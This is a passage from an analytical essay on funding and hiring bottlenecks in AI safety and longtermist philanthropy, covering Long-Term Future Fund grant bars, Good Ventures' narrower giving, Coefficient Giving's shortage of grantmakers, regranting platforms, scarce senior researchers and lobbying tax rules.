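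The Long-Term Future Fund gave donors a clearer view of its bar in August 2023. Its grantmakers score each application from −5 to +5 and approve it if the average is high enough. The pass mark had been 2.0 before November 2022, rose to 2.5 after FTX's failure, and reached 2.9 by the time of the post. The fund had about $1 million for the next six months and wanted $5 million. It made up typical grants, based on real applications, to show what different amounts would pay for:

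| Money for six months | Pass mark | Example of what it would add |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | $120,000 for someone with a machine-learning PhD to spend a year on a new way of interpreting AI models |
| $5 million | 2.5 | $75,000 for a gifted master's graduate to work on safety tests with a senior researcher for nine months |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | $10,000 to teach project management to staff at longtermist organisations |
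| $10 million | Lower than ever before | $2,000 for a student to present a paper that the grantmakers don't think matters much |

The grants in the second row are for work that people were ready to do but the fund couldn't fully pay for. In this part of the field, an extra dollar would have led to more work that same year. The value of extra money falls quickly further down, though, as Shlegeris's view would also suggest. One grantmaker described a typical borderline applicant as a recent graduate of a leading university with some relevant experience and a proposal that nobody at the fund found very compelling. Such an applicant would have been just above the pass mark before November 2022 and a little below it afterwards.

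The pass mark rose partly because donations had fallen and partly because the fund was receiving more and better applications. If the fund had kept its old mark of 2.0, it would have spent $7.5 million in six months, more than in any six-month period before FTX's collapse. So the overhang was shrinking because there was both less money and more good projects to fund. The fund was trying to raise money when it wrote this, so it had reason to choose appealing examples, though the last two rows don't seem chosen to make it look good.

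The fund generally doesn't save money from one year to the next. It lowers its pass mark when donations rise and raises it when they fall, so every change in donations affects applicants. Open Philanthropy was offering $2 for every $1 that others gave to the fund, so a small donor who had saved some money could have had an unusually large effect in 2023.

Some of the people who missed out were trying to change careers. In November 2023, the fund published disguised versions of promising applications that it had turned down only for lack of money. A software engineer with seven years' experience had asked for $50,000 to spend six months retraining for AI safety, at half their old salary. A British policy researcher needed about $10,000, mainly for an immigration lawyer, to take up informal job offers from the US government. There seems to be no good count of how many people left the field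 after losing a grant, or gave up before entering it. But the timing was especially hard on those who had followed the advice of 2021 and early 2022. They had gone into direct work because people were scarcer than money, and some were looking for their second grant just as the funders raised their standards. Young biomedical scientists in the US had faced a similar problem when the doubling of their field's budget ended in 2003.

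### Good Ventures narrows its giving

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas and would not enter new ones for the time being. These areas made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one programme. It still planned to increase its giving overall. It explained that each area took up its leaders' time and attention, and that they felt stretched too thin. It stressed that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work.

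So money was short only from the grantees' point of view. Good Ventures ruled out whole areas, so a grant could do a great deal of good per dollar and still be ineligible, whereas a higher bar would have removed the least effective grants in every area. Dustin Moskovitz explained in the comments on Open Philanthropy's announcement that every area used up some of his energy, and that he found this hard when he wasn't convinced by the work, giving insect welfare as an example. Good Ventures also didn't plan to fund research on whether AI systems could have morally important interests. Neither organisation published a full list of the excluded areas, according to *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*, so other donors had to find out from grantees where the gaps were.

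Alexander Berger, who heads Open Philanthropy, called this heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk and expected other donors to find better opportunities as a result. Moskovitz had hoped that FTX was the start of a trend towards several large donors, and he became fixated on the problem again when FTX disappeared. A commenter who had worked on the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants, both meant to widen the range of funders, complained that Open Philanthropy had discouraged those efforts. Moskovitz accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time. In October 2025, Good Ventures partly reversed course and became open to funding work on the moral status of AI and more AI policy work from the political right.

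### Openings for other donors

By the end of 2024, Todd was telling donors that AI safety needed their money. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, which 80,000 Hours republished in January 2025, drew on his work as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. More than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures. Todd guessed that groups Good Ventures wouldn't fund could apply for only about a quarter of the available money, and that they had faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups in the latest round.

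These groups included Republican-leaning think tanks, rationality community organisations such as Lightcone, and groups doing outreach to school pupils. Foreign think tanks were often short of money too, because many didn't want to seem influenced by America. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in the round but gave more than $19 million, and some good projects still went unfunded. Non-Trivial, which helps students plan careers working on major world problems, had won $1 million from the Future Fund in 2022 and now had a $1 million funding gap. SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics, had won $1.2 million in 2022. It got $250,000 from the 2024 round, and Todd would have been happy to see it get $1 million.

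His estimates are rough, and he had helped choose some of the grants he was describing. They also don't show that money was scarce throughout AI safety. In early 2025, Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered about $40 million over five months for technical work, with substantially more available if there were enough good applications. A researcher with a strong technical proposal could therefore find funding, even as a conservative think tank concerned with the same risks struggled to pay its staff.

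Cotton-Barratt was right that an overhang can end, although this one ended only for some groups. His argument that someone will spend saved money later needs more qualification. Bankman-Fried's fortune was the largest addition to the movement's savings, and it disappeared when the field needed it most. Open Philanthropy's money survived, but it spent that money at a pace meant to make it last for decades, and from 2024 some groups were excluded wherever it set its funding bar. Savings were most useful to donors who had avoided FTX's risks and were free to fund whatever the largest donor wouldn't. Todd's 2021 advice to hold different assets from the big donors had been good, and by 2024 it also helped to have different funding preferences from theirs.

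Todd expected other donors to cover the most pressing gaps within a couple of years, which was a reason to give quickly. One reader replied that the article had persuaded them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than planned so they could donate sooner.

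## The shortage of people to assess and create grants

Someone with $200,000 to give away can pick a group from Todd's article and send the money the same week. A funder giving away hundreds of millions of dollars needs grantmakers to find projects, assess them and recommend which to fund. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, thinks it has too few. If so, good projects can go unfunded even when there is money for them.

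### From a donor's account to finished work

Several things have to happen before a donation pays for any research. A grantmaker finds a project, or its founder applies. The grantmaker then vets it by reading the plan, checking the budget and asking about the people involved. Senior staff approve the grant, and somebody draws up the contract and sends the money. The grantee can hire people to do the work only after all these steps.

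The step with the least capacity limits how much gets done. Suppose a foundation wants to spend $500 million this year, and projects above its funding bar could use $300 million and have people ready to start. The foundation has five grantmakers, who can each vet $30 million of grants a year. It will spend $150 million, leaving another $150 million of good work unfunded and $350 million in the bank. If its donor adds $100 million, it will still make only $150 million of grants this year. Each additional grantmaker, up to the tenth, would add $30 million of grants. An eleventh would have no projects above the bar left to fund, unless they could get new ones started.

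In this example, people are available to do the work, unlike in a funding overhang, but nobody has had time to assess them. An outsider sees a rich foundation with unspent money in both cases, but a second donor's dollar has a very different value in each. If only the foundation's grantmakers are scarce, a donor who can judge a project without their help can fund work that would otherwise have to wait.

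Julian Hazell spent two and a half years as an AI governance grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) recalls regularly seeing proposals that were plausibly above the bar get rejected, or wait longer than they should have, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. The organisation's technical team also had to "aggressively triage" promising proposals, according to its job advert, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025). Hazell and the team were both trying to attract grantmakers, so they had a reason to stress the shortage, but they were also in a good position to know about it.

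### Judging applications and creating projects

Hazell calls assessing the proposals that arrive "passive grantmaking". The grantmaker may still suggest a bigger budget, or make the second half of a grant depend on the results of the first. In active grantmaking, the grantmaker spots a gap in the field and recruits someone to fill it. Luke Muehlhauser, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as lukeprog, writes in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that his team identifies an important gap, searches for a strong founder, and helps that person get started quickly. He thinks dozens of new projects need to exist, such as a credible scorecard for AI companies and more specialised outside auditors.

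Creating grants takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. Working out what a field lacks means reading a lot and talking to many people, and the best founders usually have good jobs already. The effort can also end without a grant. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026) describes a grantmaker who persuades someone to apply, realises during the assessment that the person isn't right for the project, and has to say no.

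Some invented figures show how large the difference could be:

| Type of grant | Size | Grantmaker's time | Money moved per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewal for a trusted organisation | $5 million | 2 weeks | $2.5 million |
| New application | $500,000 | 1 week | $500,000 |
| New organisation the grantmaker helps to create | $2 million | 12 weeks | $170,000 |

A funder with plenty of money and too few grantmakers should compare grants by how much good they do per week of a grantmaker's time. With these figures, the new organisation has to do about fifteen times as much good per dollar as the renewal to be an equally good use of a week. In practice the required multiple is somewhat lower, because money not granted this year keeps some of its value. Renewals also run out, and a new organisation may later need large renewals of its own.

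MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, grew in this way. Hazell quotes Coefficient Giving's chief executive as saying that it was some students' side project when it received its first $250,000 in 2019. Its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of about 100 people each, and reports that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. That percentage probably overstates the programme's effect, because MATS admits only 4 to 7% of applicants and some of those admitted would have entered the field anyway.

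*Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (Mendel, 2025) gives another example. Jason Gross, a researcher, asked the grantmaker Jake Mendel for $10,000 of computing time for an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to think bigger, and eventually gave him and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million. They founded Theorem, a start-up that works on proving mathematically that software does what it should, and later raised money at one of the highest valuations in their start-up programme's cohort. Both say they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. So Mendel made a real difference to what they did, although a high valuation is poor evidence that the company will make AI safer.

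Muehlhauser's team has moved towards active grantmaking because many gaps have attracted no good applications, and it closed an open call for proposals to free up time for this. Aaron Scher, a commenter on his post, wanted much more evidence that the approach works. In his experience, building up a field is very hard, and he thought a funder with lots of money but few strong applicants might do better to stop hiring grantmakers and have some of its existing ones do the work themselves. Another commenter, Buhl, learned from working at an incubator that founding one project is usually more effective than getting other people to found a couple. Muehlhauser reports strong success so far but gives no figures, and Hazell says that many of the most impressive cases are too sensitive to publish. A sceptic therefore has only a few selected successes to judge by and no count of the failed attempts.

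### What happened when one team tripled

The best evidence that more grantmakers lead to more good grants comes from Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team. The team made $40 million of grants in 2024 and over $140 million in 2025. Mendel reports that the team's headcount roughly tripled over the year, to three grant investigators, and that the team thinks the impact of each dollar stayed about the same. The team thinks it funded about three times as much of both the very best work and the work near its funding bar.

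The team noticed no clear decline in the quality of projects as it gave out the extra $100 million. If it had already been funding everything good in 2024, that money should have gone to clearly worse projects, like the fifth million in the imaginary charity's budget. The new staff also don't seem to have moved less money each than those already there. Three investigators handling $140 million comes to about $47 million each, and if the team had one investigator in 2024, that person handled $40 million. This fits the view that a lack of staff had kept good projects from getting money.

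But several other things changed in the same year. The team opened its call for technical research in early 2025, which drew a lot of interest from researchers. Coefficient Giving's total giving also rose by more than 50%, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts giving to technical safety, security and building up the field at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. A funder that has decided to spend more will hire more staff, so that decision could explain the growth in both staff and grants. To isolate the effect of the extra staff, we would need to compare the team with a similar one that received the extra money and the open call but no extra people. That team might have managed $80 million by making larger grants, or it might have stayed near $40 million.

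The judgement about impact is weaker evidence than the dollar figures. The people who chose the grants also rated them, most of the 2025 grants were too recent to have produced much, and Mendel was writing to recruit colleagues. Outside researchers could test the judgement better by waiting until the work was finished and comparing a random sample of grants from both years, without knowing which year each came from. Even then, they couldn't observe how much a grant reduced the risk of catastrophe, which is part of what grantmakers care about.

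Peter Favaloro, who set up the expanded technical team, had earlier given a more mixed account. He agreed that the organisation's technical work had suffered from too little grantmaking capacity. Yet when he and his colleagues tried to find out what they were missing, they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to start. This suggests that there wasn't a large backlog of excellent proposals waiting to be assessed. More staff may still have led to more good grants, because Mendel spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, by writing calls for them or suggesting research ideas to people.

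A grantmaker's expertise also seems to matter. A colleague who commented on Mendel's post thought that without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less useful grants for theory and for interpretability (research into what happens inside AI models). The colleague knew those areas less well, so would have attracted weaker proposals and taken longer to judge them. If so, a third investigator who knows a neglected subject may add more than the second did, while one who knows the same subjects as existing staff may add much less.

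### Counting the grantmakers

In March 2026, Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants, or perhaps 70 to 90 if programme leaders, advisers and people in related jobs are included. Hazell spent twenty minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it. The group of 30 to 60 directed hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025. Austin Chen, who runs a smaller funding platform, commented that this is roughly $10 million a year per grantmaker, and that the roughly 1,000 people working full-time on AI safety outnumber grantmakers by about twenty to one. He wondered whether that ratio was too high or too low.

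In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Marcus Abramovitch said there seemed to be plenty of grantmakers. He extrapolated from Stephen McAleese's earlier counts and estimated that there were about 1,400 workers, or 28 for each of 50 grantmakers. If a typical organisation has ten staff, each grantmaker has fewer than three organisations to look after. The workload should be lighter still, because many of these workers have jobs at AI companies or in government and need no grants, and many grants are renewals. Another commenter thought the number of workers per grantmaker was low compared with fields such as space technology, where an application can run to 75 pages and need a specialist to judge it.

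A Coefficient Giving grantmaker who posts as "cb" replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that Abramovitch should instead have compared the number of grantmakers with the number of people who could be working on AI safety if funded. Bringing such people into the field is among the team's top priorities. Renewals can also take time for good reasons, because a grantmaker may help a grantee plan, hire and expand.

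Abramovitch wasn't convinced. He said that if there were one grantmaker for every worker, everyone would agree that some of the grantmakers should do something else. In his view, if a funder has more money than good projects, perhaps its talented staff should run projects themselves.

He is right that the ratio could be too low, but these estimates can't show that it is. With 1,000 to 1,400 workers and 30 to 60 grantmakers, there are 17 to 47 workers per grantmaker. More importantly, the ratio is an average, and a funder deciding whether to hire needs to know what the next grantmaker would add. Suppose a new one moves $30 million a year, and employing a researcher costs $300,000 including equipment. The grants pay for 100 researchers. If three-quarters of them would have found funding anyway, the grantmaker has still added 25, far more than one person could contribute by doing research. But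 if there are no spare researchers, the grantees will hire from each other, and the field will gain almost nobody.

### Muehlhauser's claim and the replies

Muehlhauser made a stronger claim than Hazell in his post of 13 May 2026, writing that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably move more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Without that hire, he argued, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. His team often had no acceptable substitute when a strong candidate turned down an offer, and it routinely hired fewer people than it had planned to.

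The highest salary in the technical team's advert was $286,737, which is less than 1% of $30 million. If the post stays empty, Good Ventures can still give away the $30 million in a later year, but the field loses the benefit of having the money sooner. Coefficient Giving thinks this benefit is large because organisations need time to hire and make plans, so money they receive today is worth more than money they receive in two years. The loss grows if the funder is still short of staff next year and the money has to wait again.

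Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has been a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found the claim hard to believe. He could immediately name five organisations that could each use another $10 million: the research groups Palisade and Apollo, METR, MATS, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism. The fund hires people for a month or two, and they direct millions of dollars to such groups on the common-sense grounds that the groups seem good and short of money. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if it is too hard to do well that quickly, the fund must be doing harm and ought to stop.

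Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five groups individually but gave four reasons why a good organisation might still want money:

- It may be trying to rely less on Coefficient Giving, and money from elsewhere is scarcer.
- It could use the money well, but not well enough to clear Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It may have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, and the staff can't investigate every grantee again every few months.
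- It may be waiting for a renewal or expansion that nobody has had time to look at.

Only the last two reasons involve a shortage of grantmakers. In the first case the organisation needs another donor, and in the second it is below the funding bar, like project D in the earlier example. Without knowing which reason applied to which group, Alexander couldn't tell how much of his $50 million was held up by a shortage of staff. Another commenter pointed out that Coefficient Giving had funded almost all five, mostly within the past year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had not come close to filling the gap either. Its 2025 round recommended $1.13 million for Palisade, $783,000 for Tarbell, $548,000 for METR and $289,000 for MATS, about $2.8 million in all.

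On the fund's quick method, Muehlhauser answered that nearly all its grants go to applicants, whereas most of the new staff time on his own team would go into strategy and active grantmaking. He also knew things about some of the fund's grantees that made him pessimistic, and wondered whether its recommenders would have decided differently with more time. Alexander's two options leave out the possibility that quick grants do good on average but include some mistakes. A commenter, Larks, sensibly suggested that Coefficient Giving could tell the fund which of the four reasons applied to each applicant, which would take much less time than a second investigation.

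Buhl asked why Coefficient Giving didn't investigate less, since its grantmakers seemed to spend a lot of time forming detailed views of each project and could assess more projects if they accepted more uncertainty. Hazell replied in June that, as far as he could tell, AI safety funders were already investigating less rigorously than a year before. By September, Coefficient Giving had shortened its investigations, and a typical grant needed approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved $10 million for a new institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman twelve days after their first conversation.

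The effect on spending seems to have been large. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in August 2026, about as much as in the whole of 2025. Some very large grants contributed, but the number of grantmakers is very unlikely to have grown twelvefold to match. So part of the shortage in the spring came from procedures that the organisation could change. It still calls staff time its main limit, and nobody knows yet whether the faster grants are worse. One commenter cited, as a reason for caution, an early grant to OpenAI that looks fairly terrible in hindsight.

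### Why funders don't hire more of the applicants

Muehlhauser wrote that his organisation had extended its deadline because too few people had applied. In late June, an unsuccessful applicant posted the rejection email, which mentioned more than 1,500 applications, and concluded that the shortage was imaginary. The roles also covered work outside AI, but the applicants' annoyance was understandable. Alexander had warned about this pattern, and said it was the main reason he no longer urged suitable friends to apply when organisations asked for help.

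Even with fifteen hundred applications, there may have been too few people above the hiring bar. Mendel says that his team wants people who could succeed as researchers, and that most such people prefer to stay in research. Strong researchers sometimes lack other skills the job needs. Hazell adds that grantmakers control a lot of money, and that a busy manager can't check their decisions as easily as a piece of research. Recent graduates can do the work, and Muehlhauser names four whom his team hired at that stage, though another commenter noted that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford. But each junior hire needs some of a manager's time.

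The hiring bar may still be in the wrong place. Suppose a weaker grantmaker's choices would do 70% as much good per dollar as the team's usual grants. If a better grantmaker could spend the same money next year, hiring the weaker one makes sense only if waiting a year would reduce the good the money does by more than 30%. If the team will be short of staff for many years, the case for hiring the weaker one is much stronger. Mendel worries that a much lower bar would do diffuse long-term harm, but admits that his team may be making the wrong trade-off. Hazell thinks Coefficient Giving has probably hired too slowly. Its programme staff for catastrophic risks only about doubled between 2019 and 2022, and he puts the growth in programme staff from 2022 to 2025 at 2 to 2.5 times.

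Outsiders also have few ways to learn the job. According to *A Conversation on the final day of Inkhaven*, a 2026 discussion among three writers at a residency, funders' reasoning mostly stays in private documents, unlike policy research, which is published. The speakers want a fellowship that would give trainees access to it. A reader suggested recruiting experienced grantmakers from other fields, who would only have to learn about AI safety. In a comment on Muehlhauser's post, Peter Slattery proposed starting promising people with very small grants and giving them larger budgets if they do well. That would give funders evidence about the applicants they now reject, at the risk of a few small mistakes.

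### Giving more with less staff time

The simplest way for a funder to save time is to give more to organisations it already knows. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. It also renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than twice what it had given in the previous four years. One investigation can cover three years of work. But the funder then has fewer natural occasions to stop if the work goes badly, and newcomers without a record gain nothing. It is also too early to say whether Redwood and Epoch can expand so fast without getting worse.

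New organisations take longer to assess because an applicant has to diagnose a problem, design a project and be the right person to run it. Kim suggests separating these jobs. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, does this in its Launch Sequence. It pays $10,000 for each project plan it publishes, even if the author doesn't want to run the project, and then helps to find a leader. A funder that has already approved a plan only needs to judge the person. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) instead invites founders to apply for up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to *Open Thread 451*. A public invitation saves some headhunting but brings in more applications to judge.

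Regranting, which the FTX Future Fund tried, spreads the work among people who have other jobs. It takes little of the funder's staff time, but regrantors may be slow to use their budgets, as many of the Future Fund's were. People do seem interested in regranting. One critic of Coefficient Giving listed about ten people he would like to see as grantmakers and found that many would take part in regranting but didn't want to leave research.

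The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a version of this called Speculation Grants, which trusted individuals make quickly while the main round is still going on. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) allows a rough check on them. About $6.7 million had already gone out this way, and for about 91% of it (all but $0.59 million), the slower main process later recommended at least as much for the same organisation. That is encouraging, though the recommenders may have taken an early grant as a sign of quality, and both groups could be wrong about the same projects.

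In the main round, twelve temporary recommenders covered $34.33 million, or about $2.9 million each. If they all worked full-time for two months, that is about $17 million per person per year, well below the $47 million on Coefficient Giving's technical team. If they worked only a day or two a week, their full-time equivalent rate was higher. The main advantage of temporary recommenders is that the fund can use people who would never take a permanent job, but they have little time to look closely at applications. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the twelve, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he spent well over the required hours and still couldn't seriously investigate every application that looked exciting, so he relied heavily on rules of thumb.

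The Survival and Flourishing Fund had expected to recommend only $10 million to $20 million in the round. It recommended far more, and its recommenders had still found more good uses for money in this part of the field than Jaan Tallinn was paying for, so it published a further list of opportunities for other donors.

Lightcone Commons, a platform that Oliver Habryka launched in July 2026, aims to bring such assessments to more donors. It uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's method, but any approved funder can join, follow the evaluators they trust, and split the cost of a project with others who like it. Several funders can therefore rely on one investigation. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) expected about $20 million of grants in the first round. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, or up to $400,000 in total, and the platform takes another 3%. The evaluators'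 fee pays for work that funders find hard to staff, but it also rewards evaluators for persuading donors to give more. Mowshowitz was himself an evaluator in the first round. Its recommendations were due in late October, so the grants have not had time to show results.

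## Where people are scarce and where money is scarce

AI safety is short of senior researchers, managers and people who know how governments work, as well as grantmakers, yet its organisations turn away nearly everyone who applies. Meanwhile, some lobbying groups and think tanks could do more this year if they had more money. Longtermist work can therefore have a funding overhang in one part and a labour overhang in another.

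### Many juniors and few supervisors

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They said that many talented junior researchers were entering AI safety, but there were too few senior researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people before the mentoring gets worse, so an organisation may have money for more juniors and still be unable to take them on. Instead, it hires people who need little supervision. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports the same preference for people who can lead projects on their own.

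Perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in AI safety in 2026, more than the 1,000 to 1,400 who work in the field full-time, by the estimates that Austin Chen and Marcus Abramovitch used. Few advertised jobs suit them. *AIS Hiring Snapshot*, which covers eight organisations, counts 6% of open posts as accessible to people early in their careers, while 46% have an explicitly senior title. Employers fill many senior posts without advertising them, so the true share of jobs open to juniors is probably even lower.

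Suppose a field has 100 senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors, and 1,000 juniors want to work in it, so it can employ only 300 of them. Another junior salary or another junior applicant would add nothing. One more senior researcher would add their own work and that of three juniors. A donor would think this field had a funding overhang, while the 700 juniors without jobs would think it had far too many people.

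Policy organisations are short of different skills. The people MATS interviewed wanted candidates with direct experience of government, because many technically strong applicants don't know which agencies exist or how officials make policy. MATS did fewer interviews about policy than about technical research, but a survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organisations also found that people with policy experience were among the hardest to find, along with chiefs of staff, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). One to three years of policy experience is enough for many policy jobs, so this shortage could ease fairly quickly, whereas becoming a senior researcher takes much longer.

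Security experts, who could stop thieves from copying an AI model, are scarce too. Nearly half of the jobs at leading AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board have called for information security skills, and very few programmes train people for this work.

The evidence about founders is weaker. *AI safety undervalues founders* argues that the field gives founders less status than researchers, and that this drives would-be founders away. Its author runs an AI safety organisation and admits to having less evidence for this than they would like. No incubator for new AI safety groups seems to have reported a lack of promising founders, although Luke Muehlhauser's team at Coefficient Giving spends much of its time looking for them.

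Most published claims about these shortages come from a few employers, funders and training programmes. MATS has a reason to believe the field needs more training, and BlueDot sends readers of its article to its own course. The claim that supervisors are scarce is the best supported, partly because it isn't flattering to the programmes that train juniors.

### Why most applicants fail

MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 fellowship and made 126 offers (5.7%), according to its *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Mentors had ranked another 63 people, who went on a waiting list. Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 14 places for 240 applicants.

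*New talent is coming to AI safety* is based on interviews with 18 professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who lead organisations or help them hire. It mentions 670 applications for one post in special projects, but also finds that posts stay empty for months.

Applicants find this hard to reconcile with what they have heard about a shortage of people. Siobhan Ball (2025) wrote in *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* about applying for around 25 jobs in six months, every one of which had attracted hundreds of candidates. Ball thought that repeated calls to consider a career in effective altruism could start to look like a pyramid scheme if the movement couldn't employ the people it attracted. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked why organisations with money to spare didn't create more jobs if the problems were so urgent. A commenter, Ebenezer Dukakis,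 compared the movement to a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after the first fifty customers.

A simple example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose 400 people each apply for 20 of 40 open jobs, so each job gets 200 applications on average. If only 30 of the 400 are above the hiring bar, each employer sees about 15 good applications, but they all come from the same 30 people. Once those 30 have taken jobs, ten employers still have nobody above the bar to hire, and the other 370 people have each been rejected 20 times.

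Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, gave Nick two reasons for the mismatch. Applicants often have excellent credentials but lack the skills and knowledge of the field that a job requires. A problem may also need more people than the organisations working on it can manage, because absorbing new staff is very difficult. Barnes added that there are many useful, less competitive jobs outside the movement's own organisations.

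Nick replied that if management is the real bottleneck, funders should pay for middle managers and training. That seems right, and it would also be more honest to advertise for managers than for "people". Nick's comparison with technology companies is less convincing. They hired aggressively during the pandemic and accepted people who weren't a perfect fit, which Nick took as a sign of real urgency, but many laid off thousands of people soon afterwards, and a nonprofit with ten staff has less room for mistakes.

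### Telling a real shortage from a bar set too high

A job that stays unfilled for months could mean that good candidates are scarce or that the employer is too picky. In the interviews for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, some organisations said they would rather leave a job unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. One candidate went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team.

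In a comment on Ball's post, someone who runs a list of animal advocacy jobs said that employers had readvertised 18% of about 380 high-impact jobs between 2021 and 2024, compared with 2.5% of all the others. So employers have much more trouble filling some jobs than others. But this is only limited evidence of a shortage of people, because the definition of "high-impact" took account of which skills were already scarce, and employers may also readvertise a job because they are picky.

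Employers could test whether their bar is too high by hiring some people just below it. A fellowship might choose at random among its borderline applicants and then ask mentors to rate all the fellows' work without telling them who had been borderline. If the borderline fellows did as well as the rest, the bar was too high. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* (2026) sets out a similar comparison between people who reached the last stage of selection with the usual score and people who reached it without that score. The second group wasn't chosen at random, though, so its members may be better than most people with their scores.

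It is also unclear whether the scores measure the right things. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) compares earlier fellows' applications with their mentors' ratings. This can show which parts of an application predicted differences in fellows' ratings. But mentors never rated the people MATS rejected, so the comparison can't directly show how many good applicants MATS missed.

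A cheaper check would be to have two panels assess the same applicants separately. One of Ball's commenters, Jason, suspected that an employer who ran the same hiring round five times with different tests might choose three or four different people. If panels often disagree about who is above the bar, the field is rejecting many people who are about as good as the ones it hires.

The bar seems most likely to be misplaced for managers and operations staff. Five interviewees on the employers' side described screening questions that tested familiarity with the community more than professional skill, such as which events a candidate had attended. Someone who has run a large department elsewhere could fail these questions and still do the job well. However, one organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less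 obvious background did very well. This supports using trials and suggests that employers who sort people by their CVs are rejecting some of the best candidates.

### Lobbying and other work that is short of money

In the United States, an ordinary charity, called a 501(c)(3) after its section of the tax code, can do only limited lobbying and must stay out of election campaigns. Its donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but its donors get no deduction. Most private foundations and donor-advised funds, and employers that match their staff's donations, can give 501(c)(4)s little or nothing.

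*Stop donating to AI safety research*, a 2026 post, argues that individual donors should therefore move their money from research to lobbying. The largest 501(c)(4) group concerned with AI safety spent $310,000 on lobbying in 2025. Lobbying firms earned almost $92 million from AI-related issues in the first nine months of that year. More than 500 organisations with many different aims were lobbying on AI, so the comparison exaggerates how badly safety groups were outspent, though the difference is still very large.

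The post also calculates the cost of the lost tax deduction. Suppose a donor with an income of $5 million gives $1 million to a charity. Under the rules for 2026, the first 0.5% of income, or $25,000, isn't deductible. The other $975,000 reduces the donor's federal tax by 35%, or $341,250, so the gift costs them $658,750. A gift to a lobbying group isn't deductible, so at the same cost to the donor the group would receive only $658,750. It would have to do about 1.5 times as much good per dollar for the two gifts to be equally valuable. State taxes raise this figure, and gifts of shares follow different rules.

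A commenter named Michael thought the difference between research and advocacy mattered more than an organisation's tax status. Advocacy groups such as Palisade and PauseAI are ordinary charities and are also short of money, because most big funders dislike campaigns about extinction. Another commenter pointed out that the post's count of Coefficient Giving's policy grants had missed at least five large ones from 2025. All five seem to have gone to ordinary charities, so the correction doesn't affect the point about lobbying groups.

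Some donors also give to politicians. In a comment on *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors?* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors, estimated, without giving a calculation, that some gifts to candidates and political action committees did about five times as much good as gifts to the best lobbying groups. Only American citizens and permanent residents can make such gifts.

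There are signs of a labour overhang in advocacy work, with people available but few suitable jobs. A commenter on *Stop donating to AI safety research* had five or six years of lobbying experience and good contacts in the British government, but had found only one or two suitable jobs in up to a year of looking. Yet Barnes's survey found that people with policy experience were among the hardest to hire. Both can be true if the organisations with money are in Washington or Brussels and the experienced people are elsewhere, or if those people have worked in a different part of government.

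### The estimate of two to five times

Coefficient Giving has put a number on how much other donors can add. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) says it can typically recommend opportunities to them that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. It gives several reasons:

- Good Ventures turns down some excellent projects, including some conservative policy groups.
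- A group's funders affect its credibility, so a European policy group benefits from having European donors, and a right-of-centre group from right-of-centre ones.
- Many grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one funder.
- Good Ventures accounts for so much of the field's money that other donors can find good projects it has overlooked.

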